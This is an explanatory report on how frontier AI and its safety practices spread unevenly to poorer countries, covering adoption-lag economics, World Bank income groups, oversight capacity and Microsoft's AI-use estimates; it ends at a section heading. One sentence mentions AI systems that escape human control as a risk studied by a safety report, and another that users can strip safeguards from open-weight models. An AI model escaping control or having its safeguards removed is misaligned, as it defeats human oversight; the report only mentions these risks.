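# How the uneven global spread of frontier AI affects safety norms and oversight capacity

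## What does it mean for AI and its safety practices to spread unevenly?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across people, firms and countries over time. It is usually uneven, with some countries getting a technology decades before others and some using it far more once they have it. With artificial intelligence (AI), the practices that make the technology reasonably safe to use also have to spread. Testing, filtering, inspection and law spread through different channels from the software, and may spread more slowly. A nurse in a rural clinic can open a new chatbot on the day its maker releases it, while the health ministry responsible for that clinic may need years to hire somebody who can judge the quality of the chatbot's advice.

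### The technology and how it reaches a country

Most countries do not invent the technologies they depend on. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) notes that a few countries do most of the world's research and development, while companies elsewhere mainly try to acquire better technologies that already exist. For those companies and the governments that regulate them, much depends on when a technology arrives and in what condition.

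AI is one of the few technologies that economists call general-purpose. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* defines such a technology as one that affects the whole economy, improves continuously and leads to complementary inventions. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples. These properties make AI awkward to regulate. No single regulator is responsible for all its uses in clinics, courts, banks and schools, and because it keeps improving, a test it passed last year may no longer be adequate.

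Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Comin and Mestieri treat every technology as a series of vintages, each more productive than the last, and measure a country's distance from the frontier by the age of the best vintage in use there. In their model, that distance equals the delay before the technology first arrived. With AI, the distance can be greater than the delay. A country may get chatbots almost at once but rely for years on small or outdated models because phones are cheap and connections are poor.

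How a developer releases a model matters as much as when. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through an app or a software connection called an application programming interface. The provider can monitor the traffic, tighten a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and run the model on suitable hardware.

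The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, says that open-weight models benefit people with few resources. It also lists drawbacks: nobody can recall such a model after release, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and it can run where no one is monitoring it. A poorer country therefore faces a trade-off. Hosted models come with some supervision but make the country dependent on a foreign company. Local developers can adapt downloaded models to local languages and laws, as the makers of Latam-GPT and South-East Asia's SEA-LION have done, but supervision is then left to whoever runs them.

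### First arrival and depth of use

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and exchanges opened in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in the early 1880s. A hundred years later India still had fewer than one line for every hundred people, a level the United States had passed by 1900. The date of the first exchange is therefore a poor guide to how widely telephones spread in India. Most Indians never had a landline. In April 2026 the country had about 1.29 billion mobile subscriptions and fewer than 50 million fixed lines.

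A technology's adoption lag is the number of years between its invention and its first real use in a given country. Its intensity of use is how much the country uses it once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, use telephones to show how to separate the two measures. They plot the number of lines in each country, relative to the size of its economy, against time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right and low use shifts it down. Applying this method to 25 technologies, they found that over two centuries poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries while the gap in intensity widened.

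Economists also express a country's intensity of use as a lag in years. This usage lag is the number of years since a leading country, normally the United States, used a technology as much as the follower does now. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years, although electricity had reached Uruguay long before.

Counting adopters can hide how little some of them use a technology. As Comin and Mestieri observe, the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. Surveys of AI use can have the same defect. A shop whose owner occasionally asks a chatbot to polish a letter may count the same as a bank that lets a model decide on loans. For safety, even a good measure of intensity is only a rough guide, because the very little AI a country uses may be in its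 hospitals.

### Lower-income countries and the "Global South"

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is the average income of residents, including what they earn abroad. It converts local currencies into dollars at exchange rates smoothed over three years and revises the groups every 1 July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force until June 2027:

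| Group | Income per person in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Low-income | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle-income | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle-income | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High-income | more than $14,375 |

Lower-income countries are the low-income and lower-middle-income groups together.

The boundaries between the World Bank's income groups are conventions. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that the lowest boundary began in the 1980s as a cut-off for cheap loans, that none of the boundaries matches a natural break in income, and that the method doesn't adjust for local prices. A country can cross a boundary without much changing inside it. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census reduced its estimated population by 11.7%, and Jordan became upper-middle-income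 after its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. These revisions gave neither government more inspectors or laboratories. Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Micronesia also moved into the upper-middle group, so figures for lower-income countries from before and after July 2026 may cover different countries.

"Middle-income countries" is a broad category, in which the richest country has about twelve times the income per person of the poorest. The World Bank reports that these countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, but that figure doesn't show how much came from the upper half of the income range, and it doesn't cover low-income countries.

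"Global South" is an even looser term, a political and geographical label with no income threshold. It commonly covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia, including high-income countries such as Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In the Global Observatory article *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is Emerging* (2024), Robert Muggah of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, warns that AI rules may not suit the Global South but does not define the term. He cites the Emirates as an example of a government with a cabinet-level post for AI. The Emirates have also trained their own large model, Falcon. An average that combines them with countries like Chad or Malawi does not accurately describe any of them.

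### Safeguards, safety norms and oversight capacity

Suppose a district clinic gives its nurses a chatbot that suggests what to do about a patient's symptoms. Several things could keep the chatbot from doing harm.

Safeguards are technical measures in the model or the product. For example, the chatbot might refuse to recommend a dose above a set limit, or the company that runs it might monitor conversations for misuse. Safeguards can come with the software, without a local official having to switch them on.

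Safety norms are shared expectations about testing, disclosure and restraint, set by law or custom. One such norm is that a supplier tests a medical tool on local cases before selling it and publishes the error rate. Most norms for frontier AI are still customary. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write parts of it into law. Poorer countries have had little part in drafting these norms. The Global Observatory reported that of more than 470 sets of AI principles and rules collected up to 2024 by the Igarapé Institute and the think tank New America, 63% came from Europe, the United States and China, and 2% came from African countries.

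Oversight capacity is the staff, money, skills, legal powers and access to AI systems that a country needs to check those systems and enforce rules. For the clinic, it would mean a health regulator with someone who can read the test results, a legal right to see the chatbot's records, and the power to take the chatbot out of use.

A case from Nigeria shows why safeguards, norms and oversight capacity need separate names. The World Bank describes a medical AI tool there that was trained on data from high-income countries and systematically recommended far too many laboratory tests. No filter against dangerous content would have caught this, because each recommendation looked harmless and would have been normal in a rich country's hospital. A norm of testing on local cases could have, but if the supplier ignored it, only someone with the authority to demand the results could have made the supplier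 comply.

People also disagree about which harms "AI safety" should cover. Bengio and colleagues consider only risks from the most capable AI, including help with biological weapons and systems that escape human control. In the foreword to the World Bank's report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to concentrate on using the technology and let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". Both reports nevertheless cover fraud, cyberattacks and bad advice, and a regulator with no technical staff would struggle to deal with any of them.

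### From arrival to enforcement

Whether AI reaches a poorer country safely depends on when the technology arrives, how much people use it, when safeguards and rules arrive, and when somebody is able to enforce them. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the next. India got telephones early, for example, but wide use came much later. Even where AI is widely used, safeguards may be missing because users chose a version without them, or may work badly in the users' language. Laws can also go unenforced for years. The World Bank finds that countries in every income group struggle to enforce data-protection rules that look robust on paper. A lack of money makes this problem worse in poorer countries.

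The oversight gap is the time between wide use of a technology in a country and working oversight of it there. It starts at wide use because a few hundred early users seldom justify a regulator. It ends when someone can find a fault and get it corrected, which may be long after parliament has passed a law. There is no gap if capable regulators are in place before most people adopt the technology, or if hardly anyone ever uses it, though few governments would want the second outcome. A longer gap does not always mean more harm, because ten years of unsupervised spell-checking do less damage than one year of unsupervised diagnosis.

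### Two expectations about arriving late

On one view, latecomers import a safer and better understood technology, because earlier users have found its worst faults, manufacturers have fixed some of them, and regulators abroad have written rules that a small ministry can copy. Sometimes a late country can skip a whole generation of equipment, as India largely skipped the landline. With AI, a company that fixes a hosted model can fix it for all its customers at once, wherever they are. Waiting is also useful when little is known. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed in the meantime. A country that AI reaches late can see what happens elsewhere first. The World Bank adds that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies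 were not always the ones that invented them, although this concerns prosperity and supports the case for safety only indirectly.

The contrary view is that AI arrives too fast for anyone to prepare. It has spread more quickly than steam, electricity or the internet did, but the World Bank itself points out that the infrastructure, institutions and skills a country needs to use it well still develop slowly. It also warns that harm can spread fast where computer systems are old and nobody is equipped to detect an attack. Bengio and colleagues add that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI, and they do not limit this to poor countries. If regulators in Brussels or Washington are still working out what to require, a ministry in Lilongwe has no finished rules to copy.

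Much of the disagreement is about where the safety of an imported technology comes from. If it comes from years of accidents and corrections elsewhere, countries that adopt the technology soon after its release miss most of it. If the maker builds safety into the product, early adopters can have it from the first day, provided that it works for local patients in local languages. The depth of use also matters, because a health ministry may have more time to prepare than the arrival date suggests if chatbots arrived in 2022 but clinics still barely use them. Protection can also vary within the same town, where nurses at one clinic use a hosted chatbot with current protections and the clinic next door buys an untested tool that a local firm built on a downloaded model.

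## How long did earlier technologies take to reach poorer countries?

Over the past two centuries, the average country began using a new technology about four decades after its invention. The wait shortened greatly, from more than a century for steamships to less than a decade for the internet. But even after technologies arrived, poorer countries used them less, and for most of the period they fell further behind richer countries in how much they used each new one.

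Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so economists estimate the date from later statistics, such as merchant fleet tonnage or the number of telephones. The meaning of an adoption lag depends on how they estimate that date.

### The S-shaped curve

The classic study of diffusion is about maize. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches tracked how hybrid corn spread through the American Midwest and found that its share of the planted area rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A logistic curve describes this S-shaped path. The formula appears in Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. With simpler letters it is:

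Y = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Y is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t. K is the share at which adoption levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches half of K, in year −a/b. If K is 90%, a is −5 and b is 0.5, fewer than 1% of farmers use the seed at the start, 7% use it after five years, 45% after ten and 83% after fifteen.

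Economists explain the shape of the adoption curve in several ways. Some emphasise differences between firms, because a large company with skilled staff can profit from a machine that a small one cannot yet afford. Others compare adoption to an epidemic, in which each new user shows the neighbours that the technology works. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a non-technical chapter based on the working paper, points out that the curve cannot show which explanation is right, because it fits the data after the event without showing why adoption started slowly or what sped it up.

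To draw an S-curve of a technology's adoption, a researcher has to know who could adopt it and who has. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, explain that these data exist for only a few technologies in a few countries. The curve also ignores how much each adopter uses the technology. On this point, Comin and Hobijn cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argued that how intensively mills used their spindles was key to the nineteenth-century gap in labour productivity between India and Massachusetts.

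Comin and Hobijn therefore turned to national totals, such as the freight carried by rail or the number of computers in use. Many countries publish these totals, which rise both when new users join and when existing users use the technology more. But the totals don't usually follow an S-curve, so the two economists needed another equation.

### Estimating a lag from the bend of a curve

In its simplest form, the new diffusion curve is:

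y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of a technology in a country in year t, and τ is the year of its invention. D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the country adopted the technology. β₂ is a steady growth trend, and β₃ determines how strongly the curve bends. For a given technology, β₂ and β₃ are the same in every country, while D and β₁ differ between countries. The full version also adjusts for the size of the economy and for income per person.

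A country's adoption lag, D, can be inferred from the curvature of its usage curve. The logarithmic term adds β₃/t to the growth rate t years after adoption, which is β₃/10 after ten years and β₃/50 after fifty. Use therefore grows fast in a country that adopted recently, but that growth soon slows, whereas in an early adopter use grows at an almost constant rate. Comin and Hobijn first estimated β₂ and β₃ from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and then found the D that best fitted the curve for each of the other countries. A lag ten years longer shifts the curve ten years to the right.

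For steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags, counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. These dates can be far from the first use of a steamship. Steamers called at Lagos from the 1850s, but the statistics cover only each country's own merchant fleet, and Nigeria didn't found its national shipping line until 1959. Japan's curve fits the model badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all its merchant ships. WIPO describes an adoption lag as the time until a country's "first recorded adoption", which is simpler but isn't what the economists estimated.

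Comin and Mestieri built an index of each country's intensity of use from the height of its curve, β₁. They subtracted the average height for 17 rich countries, corrected for late adoption and divided by β₃.

Gaps in intensity are smaller than gaps in actual use, because the model has already allowed for differences in income and wages, and dividing by β₃ shrinks the gap further. An intensity of 50% therefore does not mean half as many computers per person. With Comin and Mestieri's average estimates, a 1% change in the index goes with a change of about 4.6% in the output produced with the technology.

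### Earlier arrival and weaker use

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention on average. In their 2008 draft, where the average was 47 years, they reported that the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for a technology invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the digital era.

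Differences between regions shrank, as sub-Saharan Africa shows. According to the draft, its countries adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and passenger aviation 22 years later, but adopted the most recent technologies only one or two years later. Long lags could also disappear within decades. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted later inventions about as early as members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

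Comin and Mestieri estimated that countries adopted a new technology an average of 42 years after its invention, based on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their trend lines imply that Western countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 more than 40 years before other countries did. The gap gradually narrowed because the lag fell by about 1.1% per year of invention outside the West, compared with 0.8% within it.

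The gap in intensity, by contrast, widened. For an invention of 1820, non-Western countries had an intensity of about 55% of the Western level. This figure fell by 0.5% with each later year of invention, reaching about 24% for an invention of 1983, the date Comin and Mestieri give for the internet. They repeated the analysis with other groupings of countries, with an adoption curve whose bend could differ between countries, and without the years in which technologies such as the telegraph were dying out. The annual decline in these versions ranged from about 0.4% to 0.9%. A single drop around 1860 fitted the data less well than a steady decline.

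They then calculated how these trends would have affected incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. In their simulation, differences in technology alone made it grow by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual increase. Late arrival accounted for about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, arrival times converged, and incomes diverged because poorer countries used the technologies less intensively. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the simulated income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

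This calculation assumes that the 25 technologies are typical of everything invented since the Industrial Revolution. Comin and Mestieri also don't try to explain why use of the technologies fell behind in poorer countries, though they mention possible causes such as missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that obstruct a technology. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least 25% of income differences between countries to the timing of adoption. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out how intensively countries use each technology.

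Usage lags, which compare a country's use of a technology with past American levels, require much less modelling. In an example from Fink and colleagues, Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. They also cite a 2006 study by Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito, which found that countries differ even more in their use of technology than in income.

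A usage lag combines late arrival and weak use in one number, so it can't show which one caused the delay. It is still the better guide for a regulator, because the oversight gap begins only once a technology is widely used.

### The WIPO estimates

Fink and colleagues applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar power, wind power and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks to the older data. The average lag was 41 years, and they estimated that average intensity in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. The table gives their results for electricity and four digital technologies. The range leaves out the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of countries, and an intensity of 100% is the average for advanced economies.

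| Technology | Year of invention | Countries | Average lag (years) | Range of lags (years) | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 46% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 to 10 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 135% |

Advanced economies typically adopted a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average, and African countries adopted most technologies 10 to 50 years or more after it. Trend lines show the gap in adoption lags between developing and advanced economies narrowing for later inventions. For a technology invented in 1820, the lag was about 94 years in developing economies and 39 in advanced ones. For one invented in 1920, the lags were 28 and 20 years, and the trend lines meet for technologies invented around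 1980.

Some recent technologies spread slowly. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, compared with 23 for wind power. This is partly because Fink and colleagues count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. For decades after those dates, both were too expensive for most uses even in rich countries, so a long lag doesn't necessarily mean that poorer countries had to wait while richer ones went ahead.

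Fink and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in lags is associated with country and with technology. On their own, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation and differences between countries for 28%. The two overlap because the records for poorer countries cover a different mix of technologies. Together they account for 72%, of which 44 percentage points are linked only to technology, 14 only to country, and 14 could belong to either. The remaining 28% is unexplained, although the paper mistakenly attributes it to the overlap. Comin and Hobijn found a similar split, with 54% linked only to technology and 18% only to country. A forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on which older technology AI most resembles.

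### Weaknesses in the recent estimates

According to the working paper's abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but the second figure doesn't match the paper's results. The only post-2000 technologies it covers are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years, or about 5 years across all the country estimates. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 average about 17 years, so "post-2000" may be a slip for "post-1950". Using 15 years as the normal lag for a recent digital technology would overstate the paper's results about threefold.

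Many of the estimates also failed a quality test. Fink and colleagues had 2,233 combinations of a country and a technology, and discarded every estimate that put adoption more than ten years before the invention or was too imprecise to be statistically significant. They kept 1,275, or 57%, while Comin and Hobijn kept 65% of theirs. The share kept varied greatly by technology, from 16 of 17 estimates for heart surgery to 23 of 110 for 2G and 20 of 117 for fertiliser.

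Comin and Hobijn kept about 69% of their estimates for advanced economies and about 54% of those for poorer countries. They say an estimate can fail because the data are too noisy to show a bend in the curve, or because the data begin so long after adoption that the curve has already straightened. In some African countries, use accelerated after decolonisation or civil war, when it should have slowed under the model. They suspect that the missing estimates make poor countries look faster than they were, because most are for older technologies, which spread slowly.

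Losing estimates can also change the results for intensity. For fertiliser, Comin and Mestieri kept 92 estimates, with an average intensity of 38%, while Fink and colleagues kept 20, with an average of 95%. For technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that intensity in developing economies fell by about 0.3% with each later year of invention, compared with Comin and Mestieri's 0.5%. Both studies found that use fell behind, but the size of the gap depends on which countries remain in the sample.

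Some of the lags may reflect when record-keeping began. The equation works only if adoption comes before the first year of data, so the start of the data limits how late the estimated date can be. For electric cars, nearly every estimate falls within a year or two of 2010, the first year of data. At least half of the 86 estimates for tractors are 1961, the first year of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's main statistical series. The median date for 4G is 2012, also the first year of data.

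The very short lag for 4G is also questionable because even the slowest countries in that estimate adopted 4G by about 2013, yet Bangladesh launched it in 2018. Bangladesh is therefore either missing from the 32 countries or has the wrong date. Some countries also appear to have adopted 4G before it was invented. The quality test allows adoption dates that are up to ten years too early, which matters little for a lag of 50 years but a lot for a lag of two.

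The intensity figures for mobile networks should be read with even more caution. Fink and colleagues measure 2G, 3G and 4G by the number of people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed the whole population, so poorer countries can catch up with richer ones that have already reached the limit. On this measure, 2G has an average intensity of 110%, compared with 43% for cellphones. The difference may be partly due to dates, since the cellphone figures come from an older dataset, which Comin and Hobijn used for the years up to 2003. But among the digital technologies, only those measured by coverage come close to 100%. The internet and personal computers, also from the older dataset, have intensities of 44% and 50%.

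This weakens the most hopeful finding in the paper. Fink and colleagues report that for technologies invented after 1990, the gap in intensity began to close, by 1.2% with each later year of invention. They describe the mobile figures as evidence of leapfrogging, in which developing countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones, as India largely did. But the only post-1990 technologies in the data are 2G, 3G and 4G, so the trend rests on three points, with 3G lower than 2G. It shows that masts spread widely, but not whether people in poorer countries used the networks as much as people in richer ones.

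WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* states that adoption lags have converged for virtually all newer technologies. But in the working paper by Fink and colleagues, the regression for inventions after 1990 shows lags falling by about 7% a year in advanced economies and 5.4% in developing ones, so the richer group pulled slightly ahead in relative terms. Fink and colleagues advise caution about this result, and the regression has only 12 estimates for advanced economies, which is too few to establish either convergence or divergence.

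The "developing" group also includes Spain, South Korea and Singapore. Comin and Mestieri's Western group consists of 17 other countries, including Japan, and the numbers in the working paper match the same list. The 53% average for intensity overstates intensity in developing countries because it includes the advanced economies, whose average is 100% by definition. Without them, the average falls to about 43%. The paper gives no separate figure for lower-income countries, where intensity is probably lower still.

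### The World Bank's comparison

The World Bank says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 years and the internet 20. Its summary of the *World Development Report 2026* does not define "reach" or explain how the Bank arrived at these numbers. They also differ from the WIPO estimates, and the choice of countries can't explain the difference.

Lower-income countries should have longer lags than the average for all countries, and for the internet they do, with 20 years against 6. But for electricity, the World Bank's figure of 40 years for lower-income countries is shorter than WIPO's average of 49 for all countries. The Bank must therefore be using a different definition of arrival, starting date or data. The starting date alone can make a large difference, since 80 years from James Watt's steam engine of 1765 is 1845, but 80 years from Thomas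 Newcomen's engine of 1712 is 1792.

For the internet in poorer countries, the World Bank's figure of 20 years is more believable than WIPO's average of 6. Counting from 1983, the WIPO average puts adoption in 1989, and even the slowest of its 43 countries adopted the internet by about 1993. But most African countries got their first full connection in the second half of the 1990s, so either they are not among the 43 or WIPO's curve dates their adoption too early. The World Bank's figure puts adoption in 2003, by which time every African country had a connection, although few Africans were online.

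Both sources and the earlier studies show lags getting shorter, so the direction of change is much more certain than the figure for any particular technology. The World Bank's contrast with AI is less secure. It compares waiting times of 80, 40 and 20 years for older technologies with middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT's early traffic, which measures use in a different and mostly richer group of countries. Measured by first arrival, AI spread even faster, since WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days. But poorer countries fell further behind in how much they used earlier technologies than in when they first got them, so a fair comparison with electricity or the telephone also needs figures on how much people in lower-income countries use AI.

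## How widely is AI used in poorer countries today?

Microsoft estimates that about 16% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI (chatbots and other tools that produce text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 29% in the Global North. The estimates cover 147 economies, far more than most such comparisons. In many lower-income countries, the estimated share is below 10%. Measures that also reflect how much people use AI show larger gaps between rich and poor countries.

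### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft can't observe most of the world's AI use, so its researchers extrapolate from Windows computers. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, multiply three quantities for each country:

Share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The share of Microsoft users comes from diagnostic data, which Windows computers send to the company unless their owners opt out. The data show visits to 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of total recorded activity in a month, but they mention no minimum for AI use. Someone who opened ChatGPT once therefore seems to count the same as someone who uses it all day.

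To estimate how many people have a computer, the researchers count active Windows devices and scale the number up to include other brands. They then rescale the results so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets a value of 10%, whatever its true figure, because they consider the unadjusted estimates for such countries unrealistically low. To account for phones, they assume that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic in general.

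A hypothetical country has three computers for every hundred working-age people, the lowest rate in the data. There, 30% of Microsoft users visit AI services, and phones generate three times as much web traffic as computers. The rescaling treats 10% of people as having a computer, so it estimates that 3% use AI on a computer. Tripling this gives 9% for phones. After subtracting the small overlap of people who use both, the estimate is 11.7%. With the true number of computers, the same steps would give 3.6%.

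Other assumptions may also distort the results for poor countries. People there who own a Windows computer are probably richer and better educated than those who only have a phone, so treating the two groups alike probably overstates AI use. But if phones' share of a country's web traffic is far above the regional average, the researchers use that average instead, which lowers the estimate. They also can't detect use of the AI assistant inside WhatsApp on phones.

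Some rich countries' figures may be too low. In parts of Europe most users opt out of sharing data, so the researchers mix each country's own result with the global average. If a country's raw share is 40%, the global average is 15% and people share data at half the usual rate, the published figure is 27.5%. The published gap between North and South may therefore be too small.

Misra and colleagues found a strong rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person. Part of this correlation comes from their method, because they estimate AI use by multiplying three quantities, one of which is computer ownership, and richer countries have more computers.

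### Is the gap widening?

The table shows Microsoft's estimates since 2025. The 2025 figures come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The latest figures come from a report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The ratio is the Northern share divided by the Southern share.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
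|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in AI use between the Global North and the Global South. The gap grew by more than a quarter in percentage points, but the ratio barely changed. People in the Global North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of the series and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

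The same ambiguity affects Microsoft's statement that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in the first quarter of 2026. The North gained 2.8 percentage points and the South 1.3, but relative to their starting levels, the North grew by 11% and the South by 9%. In the second quarter, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North, while the gap in percentage points widened again.

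In countries where few people use AI, a high growth rate can reflect a small increase in users. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 31% in Laos, placing both among the 15 economies where it grew fastest. The increase was 11 percentage points in South Korea but only about two in Laos.

In mid-2026, the share of people using AI in the Global South was still well below the Global North's share a year earlier. If the South keeps gaining about three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in 2028, a lag of about three years. That is short compared with the lags for older technologies, but it only measures whether people use AI at all.

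By Microsoft's estimates, about two-thirds of AI users nevertheless live in the Global South. The world average of 18.8% implies that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, which outweighs its lower rate of use. A regulator in a populous country can therefore have many users to protect even if only a small percentage of people use AI.

### Lower-income countries

The average for the Global South mainly reflects a few very large countries, including China, which is an upper-middle-income economy. The table below shows Misra and colleagues' estimates for some lower-income countries in the first half of 2025, with Norway for comparison. For the last column, they divided the share of people who use AI by the share with internet access.

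| Country | AI users among working-age people | AI users among people online |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 45.3% | 45.7% |
| India | 14.2% | 20.1% |
| Nepal | 12.3% | 21.6% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Rwanda | 6.1% | 17.2% |
| Laos | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Nigeria (regional average) | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Burundi (regional average) | 6.4% | 55.0% |

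Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate. The researchers gave the other 36, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, the average of a group of neighbours. These 36 include Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which together have more than 450 million people. Nigeria has the same figure as Ghana, Mali and Niger, although the four countries' economies and internet access differ greatly.

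Burundi's 55% shows how these averages can mislead. Few Burundians are online, so dividing an East African average by Burundi's own internet access makes its internet users appear to use AI more than Norwegians do.

Misra and colleagues left such cases out when they asked whether internet access explains low AI use. From the 111 economies with their own estimates, they picked the 15 with the least internet access. On average, 9% of working-age people in these 15 used AI, compared with 17% elsewhere. Among people who were online, AI use was higher in the 15 economies (23%) than elsewhere (20%). They concluded that access is the main barrier and that demand already exists.

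That conclusion is too strong. People who are online in a poorly connected country are likely to be unusually urban and educated, and the researchers note that people who connect later may differ from those already online. The rescaling of computer ownership also raises the estimates most where computers are scarcest.

Microsoft's later figures for the whole Global South suggest that internet access explains about half the gap in AI use between North and South. In the North 90.1% of people have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing each region's rate of AI use by its rate of internet access shows that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users kept using AI at the current rate, about 21% of its population would use AI. That would close 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap in early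 2026.

### The effect of language

Language may account for some of the rest. Chatbots learn mostly from digital text, and low-resource languages have little of it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that adoption is lower in countries where such languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), also by Microsoft researchers, uses a weighted regression to separate the effect of language from social and economic differences between countries. It estimates that the share of people using AI is about 20% lower than it would otherwise be, which would reduce a 10% share to about 8%.

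A fifth is a noticeable loss, but much smaller than the difference between, say, Kenya and Norway. The comparison also can't establish that language is the cause, because countries with low-resource languages may share other traits that the regression omits, such as weak schools or few office jobs. Malawi is a poor example in any case, because the table by Misra and colleagues has no separate estimate for it, only a figure it shares with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique.

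An estimated 9% of Laos's online population used AI in early 2025, and the share in Cambodia was below 8%. It was about a third in Zambia and Pakistan, which use English widely in government and higher education. This difference is what one would expect if language affects AI use, but four countries are weak evidence.

South Korea's AI use rose sharply as newer models did better on the country's university entrance test. Microsoft reports that an earlier model behind the free version of ChatGPT scored 16 on the test, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Nearly all South Koreans were already online, so better internet access can hardly explain the rise. But the government was promoting AI at the same time, and a craze for cartoon-style pictures brought in millions of first-time users. Microsoft also acknowledges that Korean is well represented online, so speakers of Chichewa or Lao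 may have to wait longer for a comparable improvement.

### Visits and conversations

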